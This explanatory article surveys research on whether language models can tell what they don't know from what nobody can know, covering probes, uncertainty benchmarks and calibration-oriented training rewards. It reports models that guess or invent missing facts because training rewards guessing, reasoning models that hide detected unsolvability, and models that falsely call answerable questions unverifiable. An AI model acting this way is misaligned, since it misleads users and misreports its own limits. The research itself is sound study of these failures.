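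The result is better evidence that statements about invented things lie off the line between true and false. If these "neither" statements were at (0, 0), halfway between true and false, the two directions would be exact opposites, and they aren't. Some of the effect in sAwMIL may arise because it also has to keep uninformative tokens, such as "the city of", on the negative side. The ordinary classifier learned only from last tokens, so this can't explain its 1.73.

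### Does the model use these directions?

A probe can find information that the model never uses. To test for this, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad removed the ending of each statement, leaving text such as "The city of Riga is located in". They shifted the activations of the last remaining token along the "true" direction and against it. They measured how much more this changed the probability of the correct ending than that of a random ending of the same length, and divided the difference by the variation their statistical model left unexplained.

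| Probe that supplied the direction | Effect at the larger shift | 95% interval | Significant effects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| sAwMIL | 0.439 | 0.357–0.520 | 41 of 48 |
| Bürger and colleagues | 0.411 | 0.332–0.491 | 40 of 48 |
| Ordinary three-way classifier | 0.334 | 0.267–0.402 | 34 of 48 |
| Difference between averages | 0.155 | 0.116–0.193 | 24 of 48 |

The 48 cases pair each of the 16 models with each of the three datasets. The models' predictions clearly depend on something in these directions, but the first two probes are too close to tell apart. A probe can therefore find a direction that affects the model's predictions and still mislabel nearly every statement about an invented city.

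For the two three-way probes, the experiment used only the direction for "true", so it didn't test whether the "neither" direction affects what a model writes.

### Do models treat fictional places like invented ones?

Bikini Bottom, the cartoon city, doesn't exist either, but a model has probably read about it many times. If "neither" is a state for claims without a real-world truth value, claims about fictional and invented places should have similar effects. Dies and colleagues compared the two in 21 open models with up to 72 billion parameters.

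They first asked each model whether true statements, such as "The city of Surat is located in India", were true, false or neither. They then showed the model 100 statements about fictional or invented things and asked again. The table gives the median share, across models, of initially accepted true statements that the model no longer called true.

| Statements shown first | Cities | Words |
| --- | --- | --- |
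| Invented names that resemble real ones | 51% | 49% |
| Invented names that resemble fictional ones | 53% | 67% |
| Fictional names | 27% | 34% |
| Fictional names, in statements that are correct within the fiction | 17% | 29% |

Invented names did more damage than fictional ones. Spelling alone can't explain this, because one set of invented names imitated the letter patterns of the fictional names. Dies and colleagues attribute the difference to familiarity, but acknowledge that they can't completely separate familiarity from the factors that accompany it.

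A model that has just read 100 sentences like "The city of Eustapor is located in Oklanian" might reasonably treat the quiz as being about an imaginary world and answer "neither" for Surat as well. That answer counts as a retraction, so these figures don't necessarily mean that a model lost half of its beliefs.

They also ran a version with probes, moving the fictional or invented statements into the "true" group and retraining sAwMIL. Fewer than 2% of the true statements about cities then lost their "true" label, as did fewer than 4% of those about medicines and fewer than 8% of those about words. In this version, the model never processed the extra statements together with the true ones, so its activations for the true ones stayed the same and only the probe's boundary moved. The result therefore doesn't prove that the models are stable internally and only their answers vary.

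A follow-up from September 2026 measures stability differently. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, define the stability of a belief P as

the share of statements x for which Pr(P | x) > t,

where x ranges over every other statement in the dataset that the model doesn't reject, and t is the lowest probability of any statement that the probe counts as a belief. To estimate Pr(P | x), they apply a probe to the sentence "Given x, P". One such sentence might be "Given the city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates, the city of Surat is located in India." Most of the conditions have nothing to do with the belief, so a careful reasoner would score close to 1.

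Across 12 models, the typical average score was 0.88 for cities, 0.74 for words and 0.71 for medicines. The rankings are more informative than the absolute values, which mean little because a second way of estimating the same probabilities gave scores much closer to 1. The researchers paired beliefs that had similar probabilities but different stability, then had a simulated user challenge the model three times about each. The less stable belief moved more in 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject, but the 95% interval included zero in 24 of the 36, so the effect is small or uncertain in most.

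This study treats "neither" as suspended judgement and uses only invented names as examples of it. It can't help decide whether the probe detects suspended judgement.

### Does the probe only detect unfamiliar names?

Unlike the other statements in these datasets, those about Staakess contain names that are new to the model. A probe that detected only whether a name was new could label the whole third group correctly.

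Recognising new names is easy. Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, asked four Polish models about athletes, cities, writers and musicians. For each kind there were 42 famous names, 42 real but obscure ones and 42 invented ones. A simple measure of how concentrated the activations were, taken before the model wrote a word, separated famous names from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.95 to 1.00. (AUROC is the chance that the measure ranks a random pair, one from each group, in the right order; guessing gives 0.5.)

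The signal separated famous names from obscure ones just as well, at 0.96 to 1.00. A small Polish village apparently looks unfamiliar to these models, although it exists and anyone can find it on a map. A name can also be familiar to a model that doesn't have the facts about it. The signal was close to perfect even in the smallest model, which described none of the 42 famous athletes correctly in all five attempts, while the largest model did so for 19.

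*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) lists six ways to detect from a model whether a name is real or fake. One uses a single neuron. Another uses the magnitude of the vector that the model assigns to a name before the first layer, which is smaller for unknown names. At that point the model hasn't combined the name with the rest of the sentence, so this signal can't be an assessment of the claim.

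Unlike the "neither" direction, the familiarity signal is known to affect what models write. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) found internal features that respond almost only to known names or almost only to unknown ones. Turning up a "known" feature while asking about a made-up athlete made the model more likely to invent facts about him. An entity can be known in this sense without being real. *Sparse-Autoencoder-Guided Internal Representation Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025), which uses the same kind of feature, gives Harry Potter as an example.

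Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad invented names that follow the letter patterns of real ones, so their probe can't rely on odd spelling alone. The probe also transfers between subjects, but a detector of unfamiliar names would transfer too, because all three datasets use invented names for the third group.

Staakess is also a problematic example of their own definition. A model that knows the name of every country has good evidence that no country is called Marbate, just as a complete list of Nobel laureates shows who didn't win. Support for "Staakess is not located in Marbate" should then be high, which makes the original statement false, unless claims about non-existent places have no truth value. The argument is weaker for medicines and rare words, because a model's knowledge of them is less complete.

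### What would the stars and Caesar's sneeze show?

Testing the "neither" probe on statements with familiar words but no available answer would distinguish between the possible explanations of what it detects. The table shows whether the probe should respond to each statement under each explanation.

| Statement | Unfamiliar names | Weak support on both sides | Nobody can check it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
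| Staakess is located in Marbate | Yes | Perhaps | No |
| A real but obscure village is in its actual country | Yes | Yes | No |
| The number of stars in the observable universe is even | No | Yes | Yes |
| Julius Caesar sneezed at least once in 60 BC | No | No | Yes |
| A fair coin that someone tosses in public tomorrow will land heads | No | Yes | No |

If the probe labelled the claim about the stars "true" or "false", it would seem to be detecting unfamiliar names. If it labelled that claim "neither" and the claim about Caesar "true", the result would fit Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's definition, since a model's ordinary information about sneezing strongly supports the claim about Caesar. The results would suggest that models represent whether anyone can check a claim only if the probe labelled the claim about Caesar "neither" and gave the claim about the coin a different label.

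Five sentences wouldn't be enough. A probe trained on sentences about cities might fail on these because they are worded differently, and *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* says in its subtitle that "Truthfulness Representations Rely on Superficial Resemblance". Each test statement would need a partner with similar wording and a known answer. For the statement about stars, the partner could be "The number of planets in the Solar System is even", which is true because there are eight. If a probe gave "neither" for hundreds of statements like the one about stars and "true" or "false" for their partners, unfamiliar names could not explain the difference.

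Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad describe the invented names as substitutes for content that a model could not have learned, and they don't say they have found a signal for unverifiable claims. They say researchers should check whether statements containing these names capture how models represent unknown, ambiguous or context-dependent facts. They suggest using events from after a model's training cutoff, or texts that reflect human uncertainty.

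Events after the training cutoff would be a clear improvement, because they often involve familiar names. The training data of a model from 2024 includes a great deal about Nicolás Maduro but nothing about his capture. But anyone can check in the news that he was captured, so these events would test for missing knowledge, not uncheckability. With disputed or ambiguous statements, a probe might respond to the vague wording. The claims about the stars and Caesar avoid both problems.

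## Can models tell what they do not know from what nobody could know?

Models are fairly good at identifying questions that have no single answer, but worse at indicating when they cannot answer a well-posed question. They sometimes respond that nobody could know the answer when they should respond that they don't know it.

Data uncertainty covers questions that are ambiguous or subjective, or that lack information. Model uncertainty covers questions that have an answer, but one that a particular model doesn't have. The distinction helps determine what a chatbot does next, but neither label means "unverifiable".

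| Question | Kind of uncertainty | Who could settle it? | Useful next step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who won the championship in 2024? | Data | Anyone, once the user names the championship | Ask the user |
| When did a certain village school open? | Model | Anyone with access to the local records | Search |
| Which is better, chocolate or vanilla? | Data | Nobody, because it depends on taste | Explain that it is a matter of taste |
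| Is the number of stars in the observable universe even? | Model, by definition | Nobody, with any existing instrument | Say so, and don't search |
| What did Julius Caesar eat on 1 March 60 BC? | Model, by definition | Nobody, with any known record | Say so, and don't search |

The questions in the last two rows are hard to classify. Each has a single answer that the model lacks, which fits the definition of model uncertainty, but a better model wouldn't have the answer either.

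A question can also be both vague and hard. A user might ask what the minister promised at the meeting. Even after the user specifies the minister and the meeting, the only minutes may be in an archive the model has never read. In mathematics, a model may be too weak to notice that a problem is missing a condition.

### An easy test in 2024

An early result suggested that the problem was nearly solved. Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024) studied how models interpret words like "probable" in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*. As a side check, they asked four models whether various statements were true, false or unknown. The right answer was "unknown" for 110 of the statements, such as one that somebody's boss owns a blue car. GPT-4 gave that answer for all 110 and GPT-4o for 109. Both models also labelled more than 90% of the simple true and false statements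 correctly.

This was an easy test. The prompt offered "unknown" as an answer, and the wording showed that information was missing because it didn't identify the boss. The boss's employees could settle the claim by looking in the car park. The statements with known answers covered facts such as who painted the Mona Lisa. None of the examples required a model to recognise that a clear question had an answer it had never learned. "Unknown" would have been an acceptable reply to such a question too, so the test couldn't have shown whether a model could identify why it couldn't answer.

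Also in 2024, *Distinguishing the knowable from the unknowable with language models*, by Gustaf Ahdritz and colleagues, used the older division into aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Later researchers chose categories that match what a chatbot should do next.

### UA-Bench

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "I Don't Know"*, built UA-Bench, a set of more than 3,500 questions, to test whether models can identify the source of their uncertainty. The answerable questions are competition mathematics problems and factual questions that usually require a web search. The unanswerable ones include mathematics problems with a necessary condition removed, and questions such as what people who are born deaf hear when they think. (One can ask them, so this isn't unverifiable. It counts as unanswerable because their answers would differ.)

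The researchers gave 18 models the questions but no tools. Each model reasoned step by step, then either answered the question or replied "data uncertain" or "model uncertain". An answerable question counts as a case of model uncertainty for any model that fails to answer it, so the set of such questions is different for each model.

There are two scores. For data uncertainty, let a be the share of unanswerable questions that the model labels "data uncertain", and b the share of its failed answerable questions that it wrongly gives the same label. Precision is a / (a + b) and recall is a. Their F1 simplifies to

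DU-F1 = 2a / (1 + a + b).

For model uncertainty, let c be the share of failed answerable questions that the model labels "model uncertain", and d the share of unanswerable questions that it wrongly gives that label. Then

MU-F1 = 2c / (1 + c + d).

The table gives both scores as percentages. The last row is a calculation, not a test result.

| Model | Knowledge, DU-F1 | Knowledge, MU-F1 | Mathematics, DU-F1 | Mathematics, MU-F1 |
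| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 78.2 | 66.6 | 82.3 | 80.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.2 | 67.4 | 82.5 | 86.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.0 | 29.0 | 57.6 | 70.7 |
| GPT-5 mini (thinking) | 69.8 | 48.9 | 60.2 | 89.5 |
| Qwen3-235B Instruct | 73.2 | 53.2 | 70.4 | 84.8 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 67.9 | 40.5 | 68.1 | 0.0 |
| A program that always answers "data uncertain" | 66.7 | 0.0 | 66.7 | 0.0 |

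Ren and colleagues consider many of the models' scores on data uncertainty reasonable, but those scores look less impressive beside the last row, which shows the score for blaming the question every time. Gemini 3 Flash's 72.0 on knowledge questions is only about five points higher than that.

Gemini's score of 29.0 is clearly bad. As a fraction it is 0.29, which means that c = 0.17 × (1 + d). Gemini's other score is possible only if it labelled at least 56% of the unanswerable questions "data uncertain", so d is at most 0.44. Gemini therefore acknowledged its own limits on only 17–24% of the knowledge questions it failed. On the rest, it either gave a wrong answer or attributed the problem to the question, and the score doesn't show how often it did each.

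Gemini also answered the most knowledge questions correctly, 32.3%, compared with 10.4% for GPT-4o. Knowing more evidently doesn't make a model better at recognising its limits, but the comparison isn't entirely fair because the two models failed different questions. Some of the questions Gemini got right may have been those on which GPT-4o was most likely to say it didn't know.

Two releases of Qwen3-235B differed sharply in how often they acknowledged their limits. The version without a thinking mode did so on at least 74% of the mathematics problems it failed. The thinking version, which writes out long reasoning before it answers, almost never did, although it solved only slightly more problems (80.0% compared with 78.9%).

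Ren and colleagues suggest that training for reasoning teaches a model to treat every problem as solvable, so when it fails, it attributes the failure to the problem. But a model that treated every problem as solvable would more plausibly guess than call the problem ambiguous. A score of 0.0 is consistent with either behaviour.

All five thinking versions of Qwen3 had a lower MU-F1 in mathematics than their non-thinking counterparts, but three of the five had a higher MU-F1 on knowledge questions. GPT-5 mini, which also used a thinking mode, had the highest MU-F1 in mathematics of any model tested, so thinking doesn't necessarily lower this score. Its weakness was instead in mathematics problems with missing information, of which its scores imply it caught only 43–51%.

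### Blaming the question

One UA-Bench question asks what phrase someone deleted when removing a joke from Wikipedia's page about dragons on a leap day before 2008. Models that didn't know the answer often called the question "vague" or "unverifiable". But the question is specific and verifiable. Wikipedia started in 2001, so the only possible date is 29 February 2004, and anyone can look up that day's changes in the page's edit history.

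Ren and colleagues found the same mistake in mathematics. One problem was to count the ways to place 2,500 kings on a 100 × 100 chessboard under certain conditions. The answer is 2, but a model that couldn't work it out wrote that the quantity "lacks a closed form" and labelled the problem "data uncertain".

A chatbot that says nobody can know something, when the answer is available elsewhere, presents its own limit as a fact about the world. This false claim is easy to miss because it sounds modest, and it discourages the user from doing the search that would expose it. If the chatbot had said "I don't know", the user could have looked elsewhere. Even a wrong phrase from the Wikipedia page would have given the user something to compare with the edit history.

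The mistake can also make software take the wrong action. Suppose a chatbot asks the user for clarification when it labels a question "data uncertain" and searches the web when it labels one "model uncertain". It would ask the user to clarify the question about dragons, which is already clear, and would not search the web.

Models can also make this error about recent events. A model whose training ended in 2024 might say that no one can verify the capture of Nicolás Maduro. This answer would be better than denying the capture, but it would still be false.

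Models also make the opposite mistake of treating an unanswerable question as one that they lack the ability to answer. In another problem, Marissa makes three quarters as many pounds of chocolates in an hour as Ruiz makes in two hours, and the model has to find how much they make together in 12 hours. The problem never gives either person's rate. Models often used variables for the unknown amounts, got stuck and blamed their own ability. A user who believes them may waste time looking for a more capable solver. That is usually less harmful than giving up on a question that has an answer, though the cost could add up if the model uses an expensive search tool.

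A good reply to the question about dragons would be that the model doesn't know the phrase but the page's edit history should show it. This tells the user who could settle the question and how. A model that calls a claim unverifiable but can't identify which records are missing or what instrument would be needed to check it probably has no basis for calling it that.

Asking models why they are declining to answer doesn't seem to make them decline more often. Ren and colleagues tested two models on one of the sets of factual questions. When "I don't know" was the only way to decline, the models said it about as often as they used the two uncertainty labels combined. The researchers also used reinforcement learning to improve how two small models assigned the labels.

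### Do models hold back when they should?

A model has to abstain, or decline to answer, before it can give the right reason for doing so. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. It divided the questions into six types: those with no known answer, false premises, answers that may have changed since the model's training, subjective questions, missing background information, and unclear intentions. Its main measure was recall, the share of these questions on which the model abstained.

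Their broad definition of abstention includes both saying "I don't know" and asking for missing information. If a user says that a vet prescribed a certain dose of a drug per kilogram and asks how much to give the dog, but doesn't give its weight, either response counts as abstaining, although only asking for the weight helps the user work out the dose. Ren and colleagues make a similar criticism of benchmarks like this one, which classify the question without identifying why a particular model can't answer it.

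Recall ranged from nearly perfect on the Known Unknowns set to nearly zero on a set of medical questions. The high scores fit the success from 2024, since models easily recognise the classic kind of unanswerable question. They did much worse when a question looked ordinary but lacked a detail. Larger models were hardly better than smaller ones. The small language model that marked the replies agreed with human labels only 88% of the time, so small differences between models may not mean much. The differences between datasets are too large for marking errors to explain.

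To isolate the effect of reasoning training, Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the models they were built from. The reasoning versions abstained 24% less on average and did worse even in mathematics and science. They often invented the missing information. Their written reasoning expressed more doubt, but their final answers were still definite. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) describes a similar gap, in which reasoning models internally detect that a problem has no solution but don't report it.

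When the researchers raised s1.1's reasoning limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens, its accuracy on answerable questions rose, but its abstention on unanswerable ones stayed the same or fell. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed. These findings make guessing the more likely explanation for Qwen's score of 0.0, because a model that invents a missing condition to reach an answer will probably also guess when a complete problem is too hard for it.

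The researchers suspect the cause is training that rewards only correct answers. When they tested successive versions of Tulu 3, the model abstained less after the final training stage, which rewarded it for answers that a program could check. Telling ordinary and reasoning models when to abstain made both kinds abstain more, without making them much more likely to refuse answerable questions. All the models date from 2024 or early 2025 and are now well behind the best.

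### A hundred knowable questions and a hundred unknowable ones

Mason and Anand tested the distinction between knowable and unknowable more directly in their March 2026 study, *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*. They asked four small models 100 factual questions with known answers and 100 questions without known answers. The models were more confident about invented facts than about correct ones. In 75.8% of cases, they either answered correctly or abstained when they should have.

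However, the "unknowable" half combines several kinds of question. Some are about people or diseases that don't exist, so a search would find nothing. Others are about future events, which people will be able to check later. Neither kind is like asking what Caesar ate for breakfast, which has an answer but no surviving evidence. The study also has no separate group of obscure questions whose answers are known but not to the models, so it can't show whether models distinguish what they don't know from what nobody knows.

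Mason and Anand also offer a proof that one kind of honesty is impossible. Suppose a user asks what Dr Yamamoto's 2021 study concluded about mitochondrial decay.

1. If the study exists, an honest model must give its conclusion with a probability of at least 1 − ε, where ε is a small allowance for error.
2. If the study doesn't exist, an honest model must abstain with a probability of at least 1 − ε.
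3. A model that sees only the question must behave the same way in both cases.
4. So the two probabilities would have to add up to at least 2(1 − ε), which is more than 1 if ε is below 0.5. That is impossible.

The proof is valid, but step 1 uses a strange definition of honesty. Under that definition, "I don't know" is dishonest if the study exists and the model has never read it. In ordinary English, that reply is honest whether or not the study exists. The model could say that it knows of no such study and that a search of a medical database should find one if it exists. The proof shows that a model can't always tell from a question whether there is an answer, but the model can still say that it can't tell.

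The researchers looked for signs of fabrication that don't depend on a model's self-reports. One was the spread of the model's probabilities for possible next words, which is wide when the model is uncertain how to continue. This had an AUROC of 0.757 for detecting fabrication, better than any text feature they tried. For citations the pattern reversed, with a narrower spread for invented references than for real ones. Even where the spread helps detect fabrication, it measures the model's uncertainty and doesn't show whether anyone else knows the answer.

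### How often do the newest models guess?

The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tests how often models guess when they lack an answer. The first version of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* had 6,000 questions on subjects such as law, health and software engineering, which the firm designed to be unambiguous. The firm's "hallucination rate" is

incorrect / (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted).

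The rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't get right, which also includes those it answered partially or not at all.

Newer models can be much better at this than their predecessors. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, both at maximum effort. The firm then removed questions that had become too easy, so those figures aren't directly comparable with later ones. On the October 2026 version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Gemini 4 Argon has a rate of 4%. In November, the firm reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

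A model can have a high hallucination rate even when most of its answers are right. Claude Fable 5.2 has the best net score (the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones), at 67. Its accuracy is 79%, so it must answer about 12% of the questions incorrectly and leave about 9% unanswered or partly answered. Its hallucination rate is therefore about 12 / 21, or 57%, even though about 87% of the answers that were clearly right or wrong were right.

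A low rate doesn't require much knowledge, either. The small model LFM3-1.7B has a rate of 8%, and a program that declined every question would have a rate of zero. Under the net score, a wrong answer subtracts as much as a right one adds, so answering raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is above one half. A user with a medical question may want the model to answer only when that chance is higher.

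AA-Omniscience measures only how models handle model uncertainty, because all its questions have answers. If a model declined the question about dragons because it was "unverifiable", the reply would presumably count as "not attempted", just like an honest "I don't know". Gemini 4 Argon's 4% therefore shows that it rarely guesses, but it could still be wrongly calling some of the questions unverifiable. Someone could check by sorting the replies in which it declined to answer by the reason it gave.

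## How can models be trained to keep the three apart?

Most training rewards a model only for right answers, which encourages guessing. Researchers have tried changing the reward so that models abstain when unsure, state their confidence, or explain why they can't answer. These methods mainly teach models to judge how confident to be. Teaching them to recognize whether a claim can be checked is harder, because rewards usually depend on an answer key, and unverifiable claims don't have one.

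### Why guessing pays

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts each question several times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Suppose a right answer scores 1 and everything else, including "I don't know", scores 0. A guess with probability q of being right then scores q on average, while abstaining scores 0. If the model has no information about someone's birthday, naming a random date scores 1/365 on average, or about 0.003, which is still more than it would get for "I don't know".

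*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proves that abstaining is never the best response under this kind of scoring. Of the ten popular benchmarks it reviews, nine give no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth, WildBench, may rate it below an answer that contains errors.

The paper recommends a penalty for wrong answers, stated in the instructions. If a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, the expected score for answering is

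q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t) = (q − t)/(1 − t).

This is positive only if q is greater than t, so the penalty sets the confidence above which answering pays. A penalty of 1 point sets the threshold at 0.5, 3 points set it at 0.75, and 9 points set it at 0.9. (The paper gives 2 points for 0.75, which seems to be a slip.)

With a confidence threshold of 0.75, a well-calibrated model would decline to predict tomorrow's coin toss, say whether the number of stars is even, or guess when a village school opened. It would still say that Caesar sneezed in 60 BC, which is almost certainly true but can't be checked. These responses fit the model's confidence, but the three refusals look the same, even though the coin toss calls for waiting a day, the school's opening date for a search, and the number of stars for giving up.

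### One model with many thresholds

Someone playing a quiz may want a model's best guess, while a doctor may want an answer only if it is at least 90% likely to be right. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, trained a single model to follow whatever confidence threshold the user puts in the prompt. An earlier method, Explicit Risk Thresholding, used the penalty above for the same purpose, but its models abstained about equally often whatever the threshold.

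He and colleagues traced much of this failure to a common training algorithm, GRPO, which compares the attempts at a question with each other. It subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of spread. Suppose two of four attempts are wrong and two abstain. A penalty of 1 for wrong answers gives rewards of −1, −1, 0 and 0, and a penalty of 9 gives −9, −9, 0 and 0, but the algorithm converts both sets to −1, −1, 1 and 1. The size of the penalty affects the result only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and such groups were rare.

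The researchers therefore stopped dividing by the standard deviation. They also gradually shrank all the rewards at high thresholds to prevent the largest penalties from dominating training. Multiplying every reward at a given threshold by the same positive number doesn't change whether answering is worthwhile.

They tested two Qwen3 models on eight benchmarks. As the threshold rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the smaller model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, and the accuracy of the answers it gave rose from about 68% to 81%. This was still below the 90% accuracy requested at the highest threshold.

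This training works much less well for obscure facts. On SimpleQA-Verified, a set of short factual questions, the larger model's accuracy fell short of the threshold by an average of 37 percentage points, the same as with ordinary training. It answered far fewer questions than the ordinarily trained model, but most of its answers were wrong.

### Scoring stated confidence

Another approach is to have the model state its confidence in each answer and to include that number in the reward. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, subtracts the Brier score from the usual reward for correctness. If the stated confidence is c, the reward is 1 − (1 − c)² for a right answer and −c² for a wrong one. The table shows how this works for an answer with a 60% chance of being right.

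| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.20 |
| 0.6 | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.35 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under this reward, a model does best on average by stating its actual chance of being right. If that chance is p, its average reward is p², so it also gains by finding answers that are more likely to be right. *Beyond Binary Rewards* reports that ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration worse, while this reward improved it and kept accuracy high.

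*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains why the logarithmic score would not work here. That score also rewards honest confidence, but its penalties have no limit. An honest answer at 50% confidence would earn 0.5 + ln 0.5, or about −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 would earn 0, so the model would do better by answering wrongly on purpose. With the Brier score, the honest answer earns 0.25 and the deliberately wrong one still earns 0.

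Neither rule can score an answer about the number of stars, because nobody knows the outcome, so the model's confidence in such an answer depends on what it has learned from other questions. Marking every such answer wrong would make matters worse, because the model would learn to give a confidence of 0 to both "the number is even" and "the number is odd", although one of them is true. It would also learn to give low confidence to the claim that Caesar sneezed, which is almost certainly true.

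In *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026) instead derive the confidence target from the model's own answers. They ask the model the same question several times and measure how much the answers differ in meaning. They then use questions with known answers to convert this spread into a probability of error, and reward the model for stating an uncertainty close to that probability.

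This reduced the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy on trivia questions from 42.0% to 7.2% for Qwen2.5-7B. A reward based only on the Brier score reduced it to 15.7%. On school arithmetic, which was not in the training data, the gap was 3.2% with the first method and 33.3% with the Brier reward. The Brier version was slightly better at ranking right answers above wrong ones.

In principle, one could measure the spread for a question with no answer key, such as what Caesar ate on 1 March 60 BC. But if a model replied "bread" every time, the spread would be zero, and the conversion, which is based on trivia with known answers, would rate the reply as reliable.

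Confidence training also needs questions that the model gets wrong, and these are becoming scarce. Hager, Zeng and Andrews (2026) report in *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* that the science questions in GPQA cost about $120,000 to write. They instead damage a copy of the model, by making it unlearn some easy questions or by adding random noise to parts of the network. They train a probe to recognise uncertainty in the damaged copy, then apply it to the original. On hard questions, these probes were better calibrated than probes trained without the damage, and they lost little calibration on easy ones.

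Unanswerable questions are easy to write as examples of doubt, but as Hager and colleagues point out, they produce data uncertainty. The aim here is for a model to recognise the limits of its own knowledge.

### Teaching a model why it cannot answer

Ren and colleagues, who built UA-Bench, also tried to train models to tell the two kinds of uncertainty apart. They started with mathematics problems with whole-number answers and rewrote some of them in one of two ways. The examples in this list are invented.

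1. They keep some problems as they are, such as "How many positive divisors does 360 have?" The answer is 24.
2. They make others too hard to solve without a computer, such as "How many whole numbers up to a billion have exactly 24 positive divisors?" The correct output is "model uncertain".
3. They remove a condition from others, such as "How many positive divisors does a certain three-digit number have?" The correct output is "data uncertain".
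4. A second language model checks whether each rewritten problem has a unique answer. If the result doesn't match the intended label, they rewrite the problem again, up to five times in all.

The training set had 2,852 original problems, 1,594 problems that were too hard, and 554 problems that lacked a condition. A right answer or a correct label earns +1, an incorrect "model uncertain" earns 0, and any other output earns −1. The table shows how these rules apply to each type of problem.

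| Output | Original problem | Too hard | Missing condition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An answer | +1 if right, −1 if wrong | −1 | −1 |
| "Model uncertain" | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| "Data uncertain" | −1 | −1 | +1 |

Suppose the model sees a problem and isn't sure which type it is. It gives a 60% chance to an original problem, 30% to one that is too hard and 10% to one with a missing condition. If the problem is an original, the model has a 70% chance of solving it. The expected rewards are:

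- for an answer, 0.6 × (0.7 − 0.3) − 0.3 − 0.1 = −0.16;
- for "model uncertain", 0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.30;
- for "data uncertain", −0.6 − 0.3 + 0.1 = −0.80.

The model should report its own limits. If it put the probability that the problem was an original at 100%, answering would score 0.4 and be the best choice. Responding that the question is missing something is worthwhile only if the model puts the probability of that above 50%.

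"Model uncertain" is the safe output because it never earns less than 0. A program that always gave it would average 0.32 on the training set, while one that solved every original problem but also tried to answer all the others would average only 0.14. A model could learn to give up too easily, so it matters whether accuracy fell.

It didn't. The table gives the results before and after training, as percentages. DU-F1 and MU-F1 measure how well a model recognises data uncertainty and model uncertainty.

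| Model and training | Mathematics: accuracy | DU-F1 | MU-F1 | Knowledge: accuracy | DU-F1 | MU-F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, before | 72.3 | 68.6 | 23.3 | 6.1 | 67.6 | 7.6 |
| Same, rewarded on answerable problems only | 72.7 | 21.4 | 13.3 | 7.0 | 69.6 | 1.7 |
| Same, with the new method | 73.4 | 68.5 | 53.5 | 7.0 | 69.0 | 20.7 |
| Qwen3-8B (thinking), before | 77.7 | 47.4 | 18.7 | 5.3 | 60.8 | 35.6 |
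| Same, with the new method | 77.9 | 66.2 | 60.8 | 5.8 | 71.2 | 54.1 |

The second row shows that after ordinary training, in which every problem had an answer, the smaller model's score for noticing missing information in mathematics fell from 68.6 to 21.4, while its accuracy hardly changed. This is some of the best evidence that the usual incentive causes harm and that adding unanswerable problems can prevent it.

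The new method made both models much better at recognising their own limits in mathematics. It also helped with knowledge questions, although the training set contained only mathematics. This suggests that the models learned more than the surface features of rewritten problems, such as a bound of a million or a billion, because those features would not help with questions about people and places.

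Even so, the scores imply that the smaller model acknowledged its limits on only 12–17% of the knowledge questions it failed. The gains in recognising data uncertainty are also modest compared with the 66.7 scored by a program that always attributes the difficulty to the question.

The method also has a built-in weakness, because it labels problems "too hard" in advance without checking whether the model can solve them. A stronger model that solved one would lose a point for giving the answer, so the problems would have to get harder as models improve.

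Neither label fits the number of stars, since "model uncertain" would wrongly suggest that a better model or a search could help. A third label, for questions that have an answer but no surviving or obtainable evidence, would need its own training examples. Developers could pair "What did Julius Caesar eat on 1 March 60 BC?" with "On what date did Julius Caesar die?", so that the model couldn't rely on the subject or the wording to choose the label.

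### Marking doubt inside an answer

A single label or number at the end of a long answer doesn't show which part is doubtful. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained one model to state its confidence at the end and another to write the marker "uncertain" in its reasoning whenever it reached a doubtful step.

The researchers used the same reward for stated confidence as *Beyond Binary Rewards*, written in a different form. The model's accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%, and its Brier score improved from 0.504 to 0.166. Stating a confidence of 0.358 for every answer would have scored about 0.23, so the model had learned to tell its better answers from its worse ones. The share of its errors that were strongly overconfident, which the researchers define as a confidence above 0.7, fell from 88.6% before training to 3.9% afterwards.

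(Guo and colleagues call low-confidence errors "aleatoric", although many of them come from missing knowledge.)

For the marker, they rewarded four outcomes.

| | No marker | Marker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right answer | 5.0 | 3.5 |
| Wrong answer | −2.0 | 0.0 |

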